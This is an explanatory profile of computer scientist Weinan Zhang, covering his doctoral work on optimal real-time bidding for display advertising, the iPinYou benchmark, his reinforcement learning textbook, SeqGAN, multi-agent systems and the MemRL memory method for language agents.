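# Weinan Zhang: career and research, from University College London to Shanghai Jiao Tong University

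## Where did Weinan Zhang study, and what was his doctorate about?

Weinan Zhang (张伟楠) is a computer scientist and professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU), where he works on reinforcement learning and AI agents. He studied at SJTU and then at University College London (UCL), completed his doctorate in 2016, and returned to SJTU the same year. His doctoral research was about online advertising, particularly how much a computer program should bid when websites auction advertising slots.

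Zhang was an undergraduate in the ACM Class (also called the ACM Honors Class), a selective computer science programme that Professor Yong Yu founded at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU). Yu also directs the APEX Lab, the data and knowledge management laboratory to which Zhang now belongs. SJTU's staff page, *张伟楠 教授*, lists a B.Eng. from the ACM Class in 2011 and a Ph.D. from University College London in 2016.

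Zhang's supervisor was Jun Wang, a UCL professor with a doctorate from Delft. A profile of Wang at ShanghaiTech University lists computational advertising and reinforcement learning among his subjects, and Zhang's career has moved from the first to the second. Zhang's thesis, *Optimal real-time bidding for display advertising* (2016), has the same title as a paper that Zhang, Shuai Yuan and Wang (2014) presented at KDD, a leading data mining conference. The paper's main result is a short formula for the best bid.

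### Buying an advertisement while the page loads

Advertisers used to buy space on websites by negotiation, or set one fixed bid for a whole campaign. Real-time bidding (RTB) lets them bid separately for every single display of an advertisement. Wang, Zhang and Yuan (2016), in *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting*, describe the sequence, which takes less than 200 milliseconds from page visit to advertisement:

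1. A user opens a web page with an empty advertising slot. While the page loads, it sends a request to an ad exchange, a marketplace for such slots.
2. The exchange asks for bids from demand-side platforms, companies that bid on behalf of advertisers.
3. Each platform may buy extra data about the user. It estimates how likely this user is to click, computes a bid and sends it back.
4. The exchange picks the highest bid and notifies the winner.
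5. The winner's advertisement appears on the page, and a tracker records whether the user clicks on it or goes on to buy something.

The exchanges of that period typically ran second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the next-highest bid. If four advertisers bid $10, $8, $12 and $6 per thousand displays, the third wins and pays $10 per thousand, or one cent for this display.

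In such an auction, an advertiser with no budget limit should bid exactly what the slot is worth, because a lower bid can only lose slots worth having and a higher one can only win slots that cost more than they are worth. When the budget is limited, money spent now is unavailable for a better bargain later, and the platform has to answer each request without seeing future ones. Clicks are also rare, usually fewer than one per thousand displays. The bidder has to get as many clicks as possible from a fixed sum while deciding on one slot at a time.

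When Zhang started, advertisers usually bid in proportion to the estimated click probability, so doubling the chance of a click doubled the bid. They set the scale by trying various base bids on past data and keeping the one that would have earned the most clicks. This works well in practice, but Wang and colleagues complain that nobody had given a theoretical reason why the best rule should be linear.

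### The formula

Zhang, Yuan and Wang looked for the best possible *function* from click probability to bid. Everything the platform knows about the user and the page enters through just two estimates, how likely a click is and what the slot will cost. (They compare this to a high-frequency trader who looks only at risk and return, and not at what the company makes.)

For the cost side they needed the chance that a bid wins. One form they tried, because it resembled the curve in real auction data, is this: a bid of b wins with probability

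w(b) = b / (c + b)

where c describes the competition. A bid equal to c wins half the time, so a large c means a tough market.

Take a slot with click probability θ. A bid of b brings θ × w(b) clicks on average. For the average cost, the KDD paper uses b × w(b), as though the winner paid its own bid. Now let λ be an exchange rate between money and clicks: the number of extra clicks that one more unit of budget would buy. The best bid for the slot is the one that maximises clicks gained minus the value of the money spent,

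(θ − λb) × b / (c + b).

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives c(θ − λb) = λb(c + b), which simplifies to b² + 2cb = cθ/λ. Adding c² to both sides completes the square, and the answer is

b = √(cθ/λ + c²) − c.

A higher λ lowers bids and spending, so the bidder can search numerically for the value at which expected spending over the whole campaign equals the budget.

The table shows the effect of the square root by comparing the formula with a proportional rule, scaled so that the two agree on the middle slot. The numbers are invented, with c = 50 and λ = 0.00001.

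| Click probability | Formula's bid | Chance of winning | Proportional bid | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.8 | 9% | 3.7 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 36.6 | 42% | 36.6 | 42% |
| 1% | 179.1 | 78% | 366.0 | 88% |

The best slot is a hundred times as likely to yield a click as the worst one, but the formula's bid for it is only about 38 times as high. The proportional rule bids twice as much as the formula for the best slot, which raises the chance of winning it by ten percentage points. If winners pay what they bid, the higher bid increases average spending on such a slot by about 182 units and yields about 0.001 more clicks. At the exchange rate λ, the same money spent elsewhere would yield nearly twice as many clicks.

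So the formula shifts spending from the few slots that everybody wants to the many that look unpromising. In a talk also titled *Optimal Real-Time Bidding for Display Advertising*, Yuan and Zhang recommend bidding on more displays instead of concentrating on a small set of highly valued ones. They add that, in the market data of the time, the lower-valued slots were more cost-effective and easier to win.

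### The iPinYou competition and its data

Testing any of this required auction records, which advertising companies guarded closely, but a contest provided access. In 2013 iPinYou, a Beijing company that ran what was then China's largest demand-side platform, held a global competition for bidding algorithms in three seasons. Entrants had to spend a fixed budget to maximise clicks plus N times conversions, where a conversion is the action the advertiser ultimately wants, such as a purchase or a download, and N is a weight for each advertiser. A tyre seller had N = 10 and a milk powder brand had N = 1. Five of the nine advertisers had N = 0, so only clicks counted for them. Yuan and Zhang won first prize in the third season.

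In March 2014 iPinYou released the competition's logs, about 35 gigabytes, for research. In *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset* (2014), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, one of them from iPinYou, described the data and proposed a standard way to use it. They believed it was the first public dataset on real-time bidding. It covers nine campaigns, with 19.5 million displays, 14,790 clicks and a total cost of about 16,000 yuan. The logs were recorded over a few days in 2013 and are still used, for example in *RTBAgent* (2025), a paper on a bidding system built around a language model.

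The standard test replays the logged bid requests in their original order, and the program bids on each one. If its bid beats the logged winning price, it gets the display, pays that price, and is credited with a click if the log has one. It stops when the budget runs out. The budget has to be a fraction of what the campaign originally spent, because with the full amount a program could bid very high and buy every display.

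In the benchmark report, with a budget of 1/32 of the original spending, a constant bid earned 242 clicks across the nine campaigns, while proportional bidding earned 1,594. With half the original spending, the gap was much smaller, at 1,909 clicks against 2,737. Proportional bidding was therefore a strong baseline to compare with the new formula.

The benchmark report acknowledges a limit of replaying the logs, which record clicks only for auctions that iPinYou won. In the training data, iPinYou won just 24% of the auctions it entered, so nobody can tell what a program that bid higher would have gained from the rest. Rival bidders in a replay also can't react to the program's bids.

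### How well the formula does

The KDD paper's offline results, as summarised in *Real-time Bidding campaigns optimization using attribute selection* (2019), compare the formula with proportional bidding over nine campaigns. The average gain in clicks depends heavily on how tight money is:

| Budget, as a share of original spending | Gain in clicks |
|---|---|
| 1/64 | 84.3% |
| 1/32 | 28.61% |
| 1/16 | 16.14% |
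| 1/8 | 9.19% |
| 1/4 | 4.43% |
| 1/2 | 1.94% |

This pattern makes sense because a bidder with a large budget buys most of the worthwhile slots under either rule, whereas one with a small budget has to choose among them. But the dramatic figure applies to an advertiser with a sixty-fourth of the usual budget, and one with half the usual budget would see little difference. Yuan and Zhang report that live experiments on a working RTB system also supported the strategy.

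Other researchers have had weaker results with the formula. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Bidding Strategy in Display Advertising*, replayed four of the iPinYou campaigns at four budget levels. The formula earned more clicks than proportional bidding in 10 of the 16 cases, but fewer in total because of its losses on an online retailer's campaign. On that campaign it earned fewer clicks at every budget, with 383 against 438 at the largest and 200 against 261 at the smallest.

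This test may be unfair to the formula, though. Liu and colleagues give a single pair of values, c = 34 and λ = 0.00000052, for all campaigns and budgets, but they tuned the proportional rule's base bid separately for each one. Since λ is the part of the formula that responds to the budget, holding it fixed would remove much of the method's benefit.

A more basic objection is that the derivation's cost term charges the winner its own bid, but in a second-price auction the winner pays less. *Dual Based DSP Bidding Strategy and its Application* (2017) dismisses the formula because its first-price assumption "doesn't hold in RTB".

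If the true cost is used, raising a bid slightly doesn't affect the auctions it would have won anyway. It only adds auctions whose price is right at the bid, and these are worth winning as long as θ is at least λb. The best bid is therefore b = θ/λ, which has no square root and is proportional to the click probability. This gives the old rule of thumb the theoretical justification it lacked.

Zhang and his co-authors worked this out themselves. *Optimal Real-Time Bidding Frameworks Discussion* (2016), a supplement to the KDD paper, explains that the original derivation used the bid as an upper bound on the true cost, and Wang and colleagues derive the proportional rule in full. They still defend the earlier choice as cautious. A bidder who plans around *expected* cost will run out of money early about half the time. Some exchanges also set "soft floors", below which a winner pays its own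 bid.

If winning bids in the KDD tests were charged the logged second price, as in the benchmark procedure, a well-tuned proportional rule should have won. It lost, so some other assumption presumably fails in the data. Perhaps the click predictor overestimates clicks on the slots it rates highest, in which case any rule that holds down the top bids would help. Or perhaps those slots cost more.

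The formula for w(b) rules out that last possibility because it assumes that every slot in a campaign faces the same competition, c. In the iPinYou logs, however, competition varied with the time of day. Bidding was fiercer in the morning than later in the day for the online retailer, and the reverse was true for a software company. Prices also changed over time. The software company paid about 92 per thousand displays in the week of training data and 114 in the next three days, so a value of c fitted to that week would already have been out of date.

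The best bid also depends on the shape of the win-rate curve. Wang and colleagues show that if rivals' prices are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the best bid is θ/(2λ), again a straight line, even when winners pay their own bids. They concede that real prices may differ greatly from any simple formula. The method, which accepts any win-rate curve and any cost rule, is probably a more lasting part of the doctoral work than the square-root formula it produced in 2014.

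Wang and colleagues say this in a book that sums up the field as it stood at the end of Zhang's time in London. They published it in the series *Foundations and Trends in Information Retrieval*, when Zhang was already at SJTU and Yuan was at MediaGamma, a London company. It covers topics from tracking users with cookies to advertising fraud, and they meant it for engineers in the industry as well as for academics. One chapter includes a 2015 extension by Zhang and Wang, about a broker whom advertisers pay per click. The broker buys displays at auction and keeps the difference between what it is paid and what it spends. It spreads its bids over several campaigns, much as an investor would, to limit the risk of a loss.

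### From a fixed rule to a learning one

The bidding formula is fixed before the day begins, so if the market changes at noon, the parameters c and λ are wrong until somebody refits them. Zhang later moved into reinforcement learning, which deals with systems that adjust their actions based on the results.

The basic terms of reinforcement learning fit bidding quite well. The *agent* is the system that makes the decisions, here the bidding program. At each step it observes the *state* of its surroundings, such as the money left, the number of auctions still to come and the slot on offer. It then takes an *action*, here naming a price. It receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate result was (a click, say), and observes the new state. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. The agent learns by trial and error, changing its policy to increase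 the total reward over the whole run, not just at the next step. An agent with a good policy may therefore pass up a decent slot in the morning to keep money for the evening. *Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (2017) treats the iPinYou auctions this way.

The designer has to choose the reward, and it is easy to choose badly. Liu and colleagues criticise bidding agents whose reward is the predicted click probability of each slot they win. They argue that such an agent will buy many cheap slots that barely help the advertiser. This criticism makes sense if the predictor overrates poor slots, since the agent would then learn to buy exactly the slots where the predictor is wrong. It would make little sense if the predictions were accurate, because the probabilities would add up to the expected number of clicks, which is what the advertiser wanted.

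## What are his posts, teaching and honours at Shanghai Jiao Tong University?

Zhang joined the SJTU faculty as an assistant professor in 2016 and became an associate professor in 2020. He held both posts jointly in the computer science department and the John Hopcroft Center for Computer Science. Hopcroft, an American Turing Award winner, was the centre's director in 2022.

He is now a full professor, though the university's web pages are inconsistent. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's staff page gives his title as "professor", but its work history still ends with associate professor, "2020-now". The Hopcroft Center's profile, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Weinan Zhang*, lists him as a tenure-track associate professor, but the newest paper it lists is from 2017, so it is a poor guide to his present rank. He was probably promoted after May 2022, because a textbook he published that month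 describes him as an associate professor. The Hopcroft profile's web address contains the words "deputy director", so he may have held that post too, but the profile itself gives only his academic title.

### Students at the APEX Lab

Zhang supervises students at the APEX Lab, often with Yong Yu or another colleague. His staff page lists advertising, recommender systems, web search, text mining and knowledge graphs among his interests. Jiarui Jin, one of Yu's doctoral students, wrote a thesis on using sequences of data to make personalised recommendations. The Chinese Information Processing Society chose it as one of ten theses to honour in 2025, according to a newsletter from late that year by Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of Computer Science.

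The laboratory also has a reinforcement learning group. Xihuai Wang joined the university as a doctoral student after a first degree at Sun Yat-sen University and defended his thesis under Zhang and Ying Wen in January 2026. His homepage, *Xihuai Wang (王锡淮)*, describes research on teams of learning agents and on agents built from language models that work with people.

Zhang also advises undergraduates from the ACM Class, his former programme. He and Yu advised one of them, Zhicheng Zhang, who then went to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate. According to his homepage, *Zhicheng Zhang*, he has also worked on reinforcement learning for language agents at Meta and ByteDance.

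### The course that became a textbook

Zhang's staff page lists three courses. He teaches CS420 Machine Learning and CS492 Reinforcement Learning for SJTU's Zhiyuan College, which houses the ACM Class, and EE448 Big Data Mining for the School of Electronic Information and Electrical Engineering. He also taught reinforcement learning to that school's artificial intelligence students. The reinforcement learning course is for third-year undergraduates and carries two credits, with lectures and laboratory hours.

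In *Hands-on Reinforcement Learning* (动手学强化学习), Zhang, Jian Shen and Yong Yu (2022) recall that some students found the course's theory difficult and the lectures too fast, while others found the gap between the theory and the assignments too wide. They concluded that nobody really understands reinforcement learning algorithms without writing and debugging them, and they knew of no authoritative book that taught the principles and the programming together.

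In spring 2021 Zhang tried a different format with the ACM Class, giving students online notebooks in which explanations and formulas alternate with short pieces of Python code. A student could read about an idea, run the code for it straight away, then change a number and see what happened. That autumn the artificial intelligence students got the full set of notebooks, which became their main work after class. The teachers write that the response was even better the second time. They are describing their own course and don't compare marks, but the notebooks do address the students' specific complaint.

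Posts & Telecom Press published the notebooks as a book in May 2022. Shen was then a doctoral student of Yu's at the APEX Lab, and the authors thank sixteen members of the lab's reinforcement learning group by name, including Wang. The accompanying videos are on the website of Boyu, a teaching venture Yu founded in 2018 and based on the ACM Class's curriculum. Zhang and Yu have also written a companion textbook, *Hands-on Machine Learning* (动手学机器学习).

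The reinforcement learning book has 21 chapters in three parts, and the authors suggest a level of teaching for each:

| Part | Chapters | Subject | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 1–6 | Basic concepts, and methods that store their estimates in a table | The reinforcement learning unit of a general AI course |
| Advanced | 7–14 | Methods that replace the table with a neural network | With the first part, an undergraduate course |
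| Frontiers | 15–21 | Research topics, such as imitating an expert, learning from fixed records and training several agents together | With the other two, a master's or doctoral course |

The book's twelfth chapter is about PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used later that year in training ChatGPT, though none of the chapters is about language models.

### How the book teaches

The first chapter explains how reinforcement learning differs from ordinary prediction. Someone who trains a predictor has a fixed set of data and adjusts the model until its errors are small. In reinforcement learning the reward function is fixed, and the data change whenever the agent's policy does, because an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. (Zhang had met this problem in London with the iPinYou logs.)

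The *occupancy measure* describes how often an agent with a given policy visits each state and takes each action there. Two policies with the same occupancy measure are the same policy. A policy's value is the average reward under its occupancy measure, so searching for the best policy amounts to searching for the best distribution of data.

The second chapter is a good example of the notebook method. Its subject is a slot machine with several levers, each with an unknown chance of paying out. The player wants to win as much as possible in a limited number of pulls, so every pull spent testing a doubtful lever leaves one fewer for the lever that looks best. The authors measure the loss from bad choices as *regret*, the difference between the average reward of the best lever and that of the lever pulled, added up over all the pulls.

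To compare levers, the player needs a running estimate of what each one pays. Adding up all past rewards after every pull would take more and more time and memory. The chapter derives a shortcut for the k-th pull of a lever:

new estimate = old estimate + (1/k) × (reward − old estimate)

If two of a lever's first four pulls gave a reward of 1, the estimate is 0.5. When the fifth pull also gives 1, the new estimate is 0.5 + (1/5) × 0.5 = 0.6, the average for three wins in five pulls. The program only has to store the old estimate and the number of pulls. Python code for a machine with ten levers immediately follows the derivation, and the reader can use it to try out several strategies.

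### Why Q-learning is too optimistic

In the preface the authors use Q-learning to explain why students need to experiment. Q-learning is a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose it takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in state S′. It then corrects its estimate:

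Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

This has the same form as the slot-machine rule. The agent moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new one, and α sets how far. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The authors remark that a student who only reads this formula will hardly notice that it can overestimate values. The cause is the maximum. Say there are m possible actions in state S′, all with a true value of zero, and the agent's estimates of them have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent uses the largest one, which is likely to be an estimate with a positive error. The largest of m numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 is m/(m + 1) on average. Stretching the range to run from −1 to 1 turns this into

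2m/(m + 1) − 1 = (m − 1)/(m + 1).

With two actions the agent overestimates the value of the state by a third, and with ten by 0.82.

The error then spreads, because the inflated value of S′ goes into the estimate for S, and later into the estimates for the states before it. If every maximum adds an excess e, the total inflation B settles where B = γ(B + e). For γ = 0.9, B = 9e, so in the example with ten actions the agent would estimate a reward of about 7.4 for actions that are worth nothing.

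In practice, some estimates are much less accurate than others, and the agent tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated by chance. If all estimates were inflated equally, there would be no harm, because the best action would still have the highest estimate.

The remedy is to keep two estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and give them different jobs. The online *Handbook for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* has the rule in this form:

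Q₁(S, A) ← Q₁(S, A) + α [R + γ Q₂(S′, argmaxₐ Q₁(S′, a)) − Q₁(S, A)]

Here Q₁ selects the action that looks best in S′, and Q₂ supplies its value. If Q₁ overrates an action by chance, Q₂ probably won't have the same error. In the example above, where the errors are independent, the average overestimate falls to zero. When the actions' true values differ, Q₁ sometimes selects an inferior action, and the result is then a little too low.

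The eighth chapter has code for Double DQN, which adapts this remedy to neural networks. Its second network is an older copy of the first, so the two share some of their errors and the overestimate shrinks but doesn't disappear. Zhang, Shen and Yu therefore say only that using two functions eases the problem. But they exaggerate when they say in the preface that overestimation always makes learning fail with neural networks. DeepMind's original DQN learned to play many Atari games well without this remedy.

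### Prizes and rankings

In January 2022 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence announced that Zhang had won its Wu Wenjun AI Outstanding Youth Award for 2021. The prize honours Wu, a pioneer of the field in China. According to a newsletter from Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Hopcroft Center, 15 of the 66 awards that year were in the youth category. Candidates needed three to five years of research experience and ideas or methods that were widely cited and highly regarded in China and abroad.

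Zhang also won the 青橙奖 of the DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU professor wins 2024 Damo Academy Promising Scientist Award* (2024) calls the prize the Young Fellow Award in English. The academy set it up in 2018, and the author note in Zhang's textbook already mentions it, so he must have won it between 2018 and early 2022.

环球网's *2023达摩院青橙奖名单公布 15名科研“新青年”夺得百万大奖* (2023), a news report on a later round, describes the prize, which awards Chinese scientists under 35 one million yuan each to spend freely. The judges are supposed to set aside publication counts and seniority and look at technical innovation, practical use and influence. Candidates go through two rounds of review and then defend their work in person. By the end of 2023 more than 60 people had won, 15 of them that year, which implies about ten winners a year in the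 earlier rounds. The emphasis on practical use must have helped Zhang, who had worked on bidding systems and recommendation.

The same author note lists support from the China Association for Science and Technology's scheme for promising young researchers (青年人才托举工程), again without a year.

In April 2022 Zhang appeared on a list of young Chinese AI scholars with high potential, which two units of the search company Baidu compiled with two university research centres. They analysed 186,963 papers and data on 89,324 scholars instead of taking nominations, and scored people on academic level, influence and potential. They chose 100 people from the main fields of AI, including Zhang, and another 50 from work that combines AI with other subjects. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Hopcroft Center reported that only three people from the university made either list.

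Automated counts for Weinan Zhang need some care because dblp, a large computer science bibliography, lists four other researchers with that name, and so numbers his entry *Weinan Zhang 0001*. Two of the others are at Harbin Institute of Technology, and one of those belongs to a centre for social computing and information retrieval, a field close to his own.

The ranking site TopSciNet, on its page *Zhang, Weinan*, lists 16,674 citations for the SJTU researcher in its 2026 data. It ranks him 2,687th of 517,648 researchers in artificial intelligence and image processing, roughly the top 0.5%. Only 2,172 of the citations, about 13%, are to papers where he was the sole, first or last author.

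That share is low for a senior researcher, since in computer science the first author has usually done most of the work and the last usually leads the group. The reason may be that the last place often goes to Yong Yu or to Jun Wang, his former supervisor in London. Zhang is in the middle of the author list on nine of the ten papers selected on his Hopcroft profile, and Yu or Wang is last on five of them.

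## Whom has he worked with, and how did his research move from advertising to AI agents?

After returning to Shanghai, Zhang kept working with Jun Wang in London, at first still on advertising. *Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, published in 2017, has seven authors. Han Cai and Kan Ren of the APEX Lab are listed first, followed by Zhang, who is the corresponding author. The others include Defeng Guo of the advertising company Vlion, Wang and Yong Yu.

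### Bidding with the budget in view

V(t, b) is the expected number of clicks when the bidding agent has t auctions and b units of money left and bids as well as possible. V is zero when no auctions are left, so the program fills in a table of values by working backwards from the end.

Suppose a slot with click probability θ comes up. Winning it at price p brings θ clicks on average and leaves V(t − 1, b − p) to come, while losing it leaves V(t − 1, b). The agent should therefore bid the highest price p for which

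θ ≥ V(t − 1, b) − V(t − 1, b − p).

The right-hand side is the number of future clicks the agent gives up by spending p now. Suppose two auctions are left, the agent has 4 units of money, and each slot is equally likely to cost 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the agent keeps all its money, it is certain to win the last slot, and each unit it spends now lowers that chance by 25 percentage points. So it should pay at most 2 for a slot that is half as likely as the average one to get a click.

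This is close to the old proportional rule, except that the program recalculates the exchange rate between money and clicks before every auction. The winner also pays the market price rather than its own bid, which removes the main objection to Zhang's 2014 formula. The agent plans ahead using a model of prices and clicks that the program estimated from old logs, rather than learning by trial and error.

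Cai's team tested the agent on the iPinYou logs and on a larger set from another Chinese company, YOYI. They report gains over proportional bidding of 16.7% on iPinYou and 7.4% on YOYI, both with an eighth of the original budget. The YOYI figure is the best of five budgets, and the other four gains were between 1.7% and 3.9%. The iPinYou figure is the average of nine campaigns' percentage gains, so small campaigns count as much as large ones. With a sixteenth of the budget, for example, the average gain was 16%, but total clicks rose 8.6%, from 1,415 to 1,536. Still, the agent beat the proportional rule in 46 of 50 comparisons.

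A table with an entry for every combination of t and b soon becomes too large. To handle runs of 100,000 auctions, about ten minutes' traffic for a medium-sized campaign, the team trained a small neural network on shorter runs. The network did worse than proportional bidding at the largest budget when it was applied directly to the long runs. It did better when the program treated a long run as a shorter one with the same budget per auction.

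Vlion also tried the agent on five live campaigns over four days in July 2016. Click performance was 44.7% better than with proportional bidding, a much larger gain than in most of the offline tests, though four days is a short trial.

The team planned to try methods that need no model of the market. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018) used such a method in *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, and *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (2018) extended the approach to several learning bidders.

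### SeqGAN

By then, Zhang was also using reinforcement learning to generate text. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) adapted a technique that had worked well for images. Lantao Yu of SJTU is the first author and Zhang the second and corresponding author, followed by Jun Wang and Yong Yu. They presented it at the AAAI conference in 2017.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The *generator* produces imitations, and the *discriminator* estimates whether a given example is real. With images, the generator can use the discriminator's error to adjust each pixel slightly and look more convincing. This doesn't work for text, because there is usually no word that differs from "cat" by a small step in the required direction. The discriminator can also score only a finished sequence, so it can't directly guide the choice of the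 third word of twenty.

SeqGAN treats writing as a series of decisions. The state is the sequence so far, the action is the next token (a word or character), and the generator is the policy. Training goes like this:

1. The generator first learns in the ordinary way, by predicting the next token in real sequences. The discriminator learns to tell its output from real data.
2. The generator writes a new sequence, one token at a time.
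3. After each token, the program lets the generator finish the sequence N times. The discriminator scores each completion with a probability D that it is real, and the average is the token's reward: Q = (D₁ + … + D_N)/N.
4. The program changes the generator's parameters in proportion to the sum, over all tokens, of Q × ∇ log G(token | earlier tokens). The second factor is the direction that makes the token more likely. This is the *policy gradient*, and on average it makes tokens with above-average rewards more likely at the expense of the rest.
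5. The discriminator trains on the improved imitations, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

For example, if three completions of a half-written line score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the latest token gets their average, 0.4, as its reward.

The quality of real text is hard to measure exactly, so the team built an artificial language. They used a neural network with random parameters, which they called the oracle, to generate 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as training data. They could then calculate the probability of each generator's output under the oracle. The score is a negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

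| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| None (random tokens) | 10.310 |
| Next-token prediction | 9.038 |
| Scheduled sampling, which gradually feeds the generator its own output | 8.985 |
| Reinforcement learning with BLEU, a fixed measure of overlap with real examples, as the reward | 8.946 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 |

Next-token prediction improves on random output by 1.27, and SeqGAN improves the score by another 0.30. But a generator that repeated a few highly probable sequences would score very well, so the test can't show whether SeqGAN's output was as varied as the oracle's.

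The team also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to guess whether short poems were by people or machines. The experts attributed 54% of SeqGAN's poems to people, compared with 42% of those from a model trained by next-token prediction and 60% of real poems. The test included only 20 poems of each kind.

Updating the discriminator frequently kept training stable. If the generator trained for many steps between updates, it improved faster than the discriminator, whose scores then became misleading.

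*Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey, already lists several successors to SeqGAN. Language models later improved mainly through next-token prediction on a far larger scale, without a discriminator. But chatbot training now routinely shares part of SeqGAN's design. One network scores finished answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to raise the score, though the scoring network usually learns from human preferences.

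*IRGAN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) applied the same contest to search. Zhang is third of its eight authors, who include researchers at Alibaba, and he and Jun Wang are the corresponding authors. The generator picks existing documents that look relevant to a query, and the discriminator tries to tell them from documents that people have marked as relevant. In web search, the share of relevant documents among the top five results was up to 24% higher than with strong competing methods, but in question answering the gain in correct first answers was only 2.4%. *IRGAN* received a Best Paper Honourable Mention at SIGIR 2017, a leading conference on information retrieval, according to its entry in Britain's 2021 research assessment.

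### Simulated traffic and populations of agents

Zhang tested bidding programs on old logs, where rival bidders couldn't react. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn in the same environment and can react to one another. This makes learning harder, because a policy that works now may fail once the other agents change theirs.

In driving, for example, whether a car can merge depends on whether others make room, and they in turn respond to what it does. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020) built *SMARTS*, a driving simulator for such situations. Researchers use it to train and collect models of different kinds of road user, then run them together to produce more varied and realistic traffic. The simulator and its benchmark tasks are open source.

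SMARTS was a joint project of SJTU, University College London and Noah's Ark Lab, the AI research laboratory of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Ming Zhou of SJTU is first among the paper's 32 authors, Zhang is seventh and Jun Wang is last. The paper won the best system paper award at CoRL 2020, a conference on robot learning. According to Synced (2020), the award committee called SMARTS "a thorough and well-thought-out system with strong potential impact" for autonomous driving.

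Zhang also worked on *MALib* (2021), a software framework for training populations of agents. Using a population helps because an agent that trains only against its latest opponent can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, and never improves. In one common remedy, the program keeps all the old policies, plays them against each other, and uses the results to work out a mixture of opponents. It then trains a new policy against that mixture and adds the new policy to the collection.

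All this takes a huge number of simulated games, which MALib spreads over many machines. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) introduced Light-MALib, a simpler, faster version for training teams in simulated football.

### Ying Wen and the move to language agents

Ying Wen has been one of Zhang's most regular collaborators. Zhang's profile at the John Hopcroft Center for Computer Science lists a 2016 paper they co-wrote on predicting how users respond to advertisements. Wen is also the twelfth author of SMARTS.

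The papers that Xihuai Wang, a joint doctoral student of Zhang and Wen, lists on his homepage show the change of subject. Zhang was first author and Xihuai Wang second author of a 2021 paper on agents that learn partly from predictions of their opponents' behaviour. Zhang, Wen and Jun Wang co-authored a 2023 paper on improving a team's policies one agent at a time. A 2024 paper tested whether agents can cooperate with partners they have never met. By 2025 Zhang, Wen and Xihuai Wang were working on language-model agents that collaborate with people in real time.

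An agent built on a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge, but it is hard to get the agent to learn from the results of its actions. Zhang was last author of *TRAD* (2024), a method that looks up useful examples for such an agent at each step of a task. He is also last author of *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, which is about agents that operate software through its screens. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) cites that paper.

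### MemRL: learning without changing the model

A *self-evolving agent* improves from its own experience after deployment. Its developers could keep retraining the underlying language model, but that is expensive, and the model may lose old skills as it gains new ones. They could instead save past attempts as text and show the model the ones most similar to the current task, but similar attempts may not be helpful.

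*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model frozen and uses reinforcement learning to find out which memories help. Shengtao Zhang is the first of the fourteen authors, Weinan Zhang is eighth and Muning Wen is ninth. The corresponding authors are Wen, of SJTU, and Bo Tang of MemTensor, a Shanghai company.

Each entry in the agent's memory has three parts: the task (the *intent*), a record or summary of what the agent did (the *experience*), and a number Q for how useful the entry has been (the *utility*). The agent chooses entries for a new task in two stages:

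1. It finds stored tasks whose similarity to the new one exceeds a threshold, and keeps the closest five or ten. If there are none, the model works without memories.
2. It ranks these by ½ × similarity + ½ × Q, after putting both on a common scale, and shows the model the top three or five.

Suppose one memory has a scaled similarity of 1.0 and a scaled utility of −0.8, and another has 0.2 and 0.6. The first is more similar to the current task, but the second ranks higher because it scores 0.4 and the first scores 0.1.

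After the attempt the agent receives a reward r, and it updates every memory it used:

new Q = old Q + 0.3 × (r − old Q)

It then writes a summary of the attempt and stores it as a new entry with Q = 0. The update is nearly the same as the slot-machine rule in Zhang's textbook, but it uses a fixed step of 0.3 instead of 1/k, so recent results count for more. Three successes in a row with r = 1 raise a new memory's Q to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66. If a failure counts as −1, one failure then lowers Q to 0.16.

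The team proves that Q approaches the memory's true average reward, provided that the model and the mix of tasks stay the same. But the mix of tasks may not stay the same for an agent that is supposed to adapt after deployment. Even if it does, Q keeps fluctuating because the step size never shrinks.

#### Results

In the main experiment, agents attempted the same tasks ten times, with feedback after each attempt. The strongest competitor was MemP, which stores procedures from past successes but doesn't learn their value. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in the tenth round.

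| Benchmark | Language model | No memory | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | GPT-4o | 48.5 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Lifelong Agent Bench (operating system) | GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 73.6 | 78.8 |
| Lifelong Agent Bench (databases) | GPT-4o-mini | 86.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | GPT-5-mini | 77.7 | 88.5 | 94.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Gemini 3 Pro | 35.7 | 52.2 | 57.0 |

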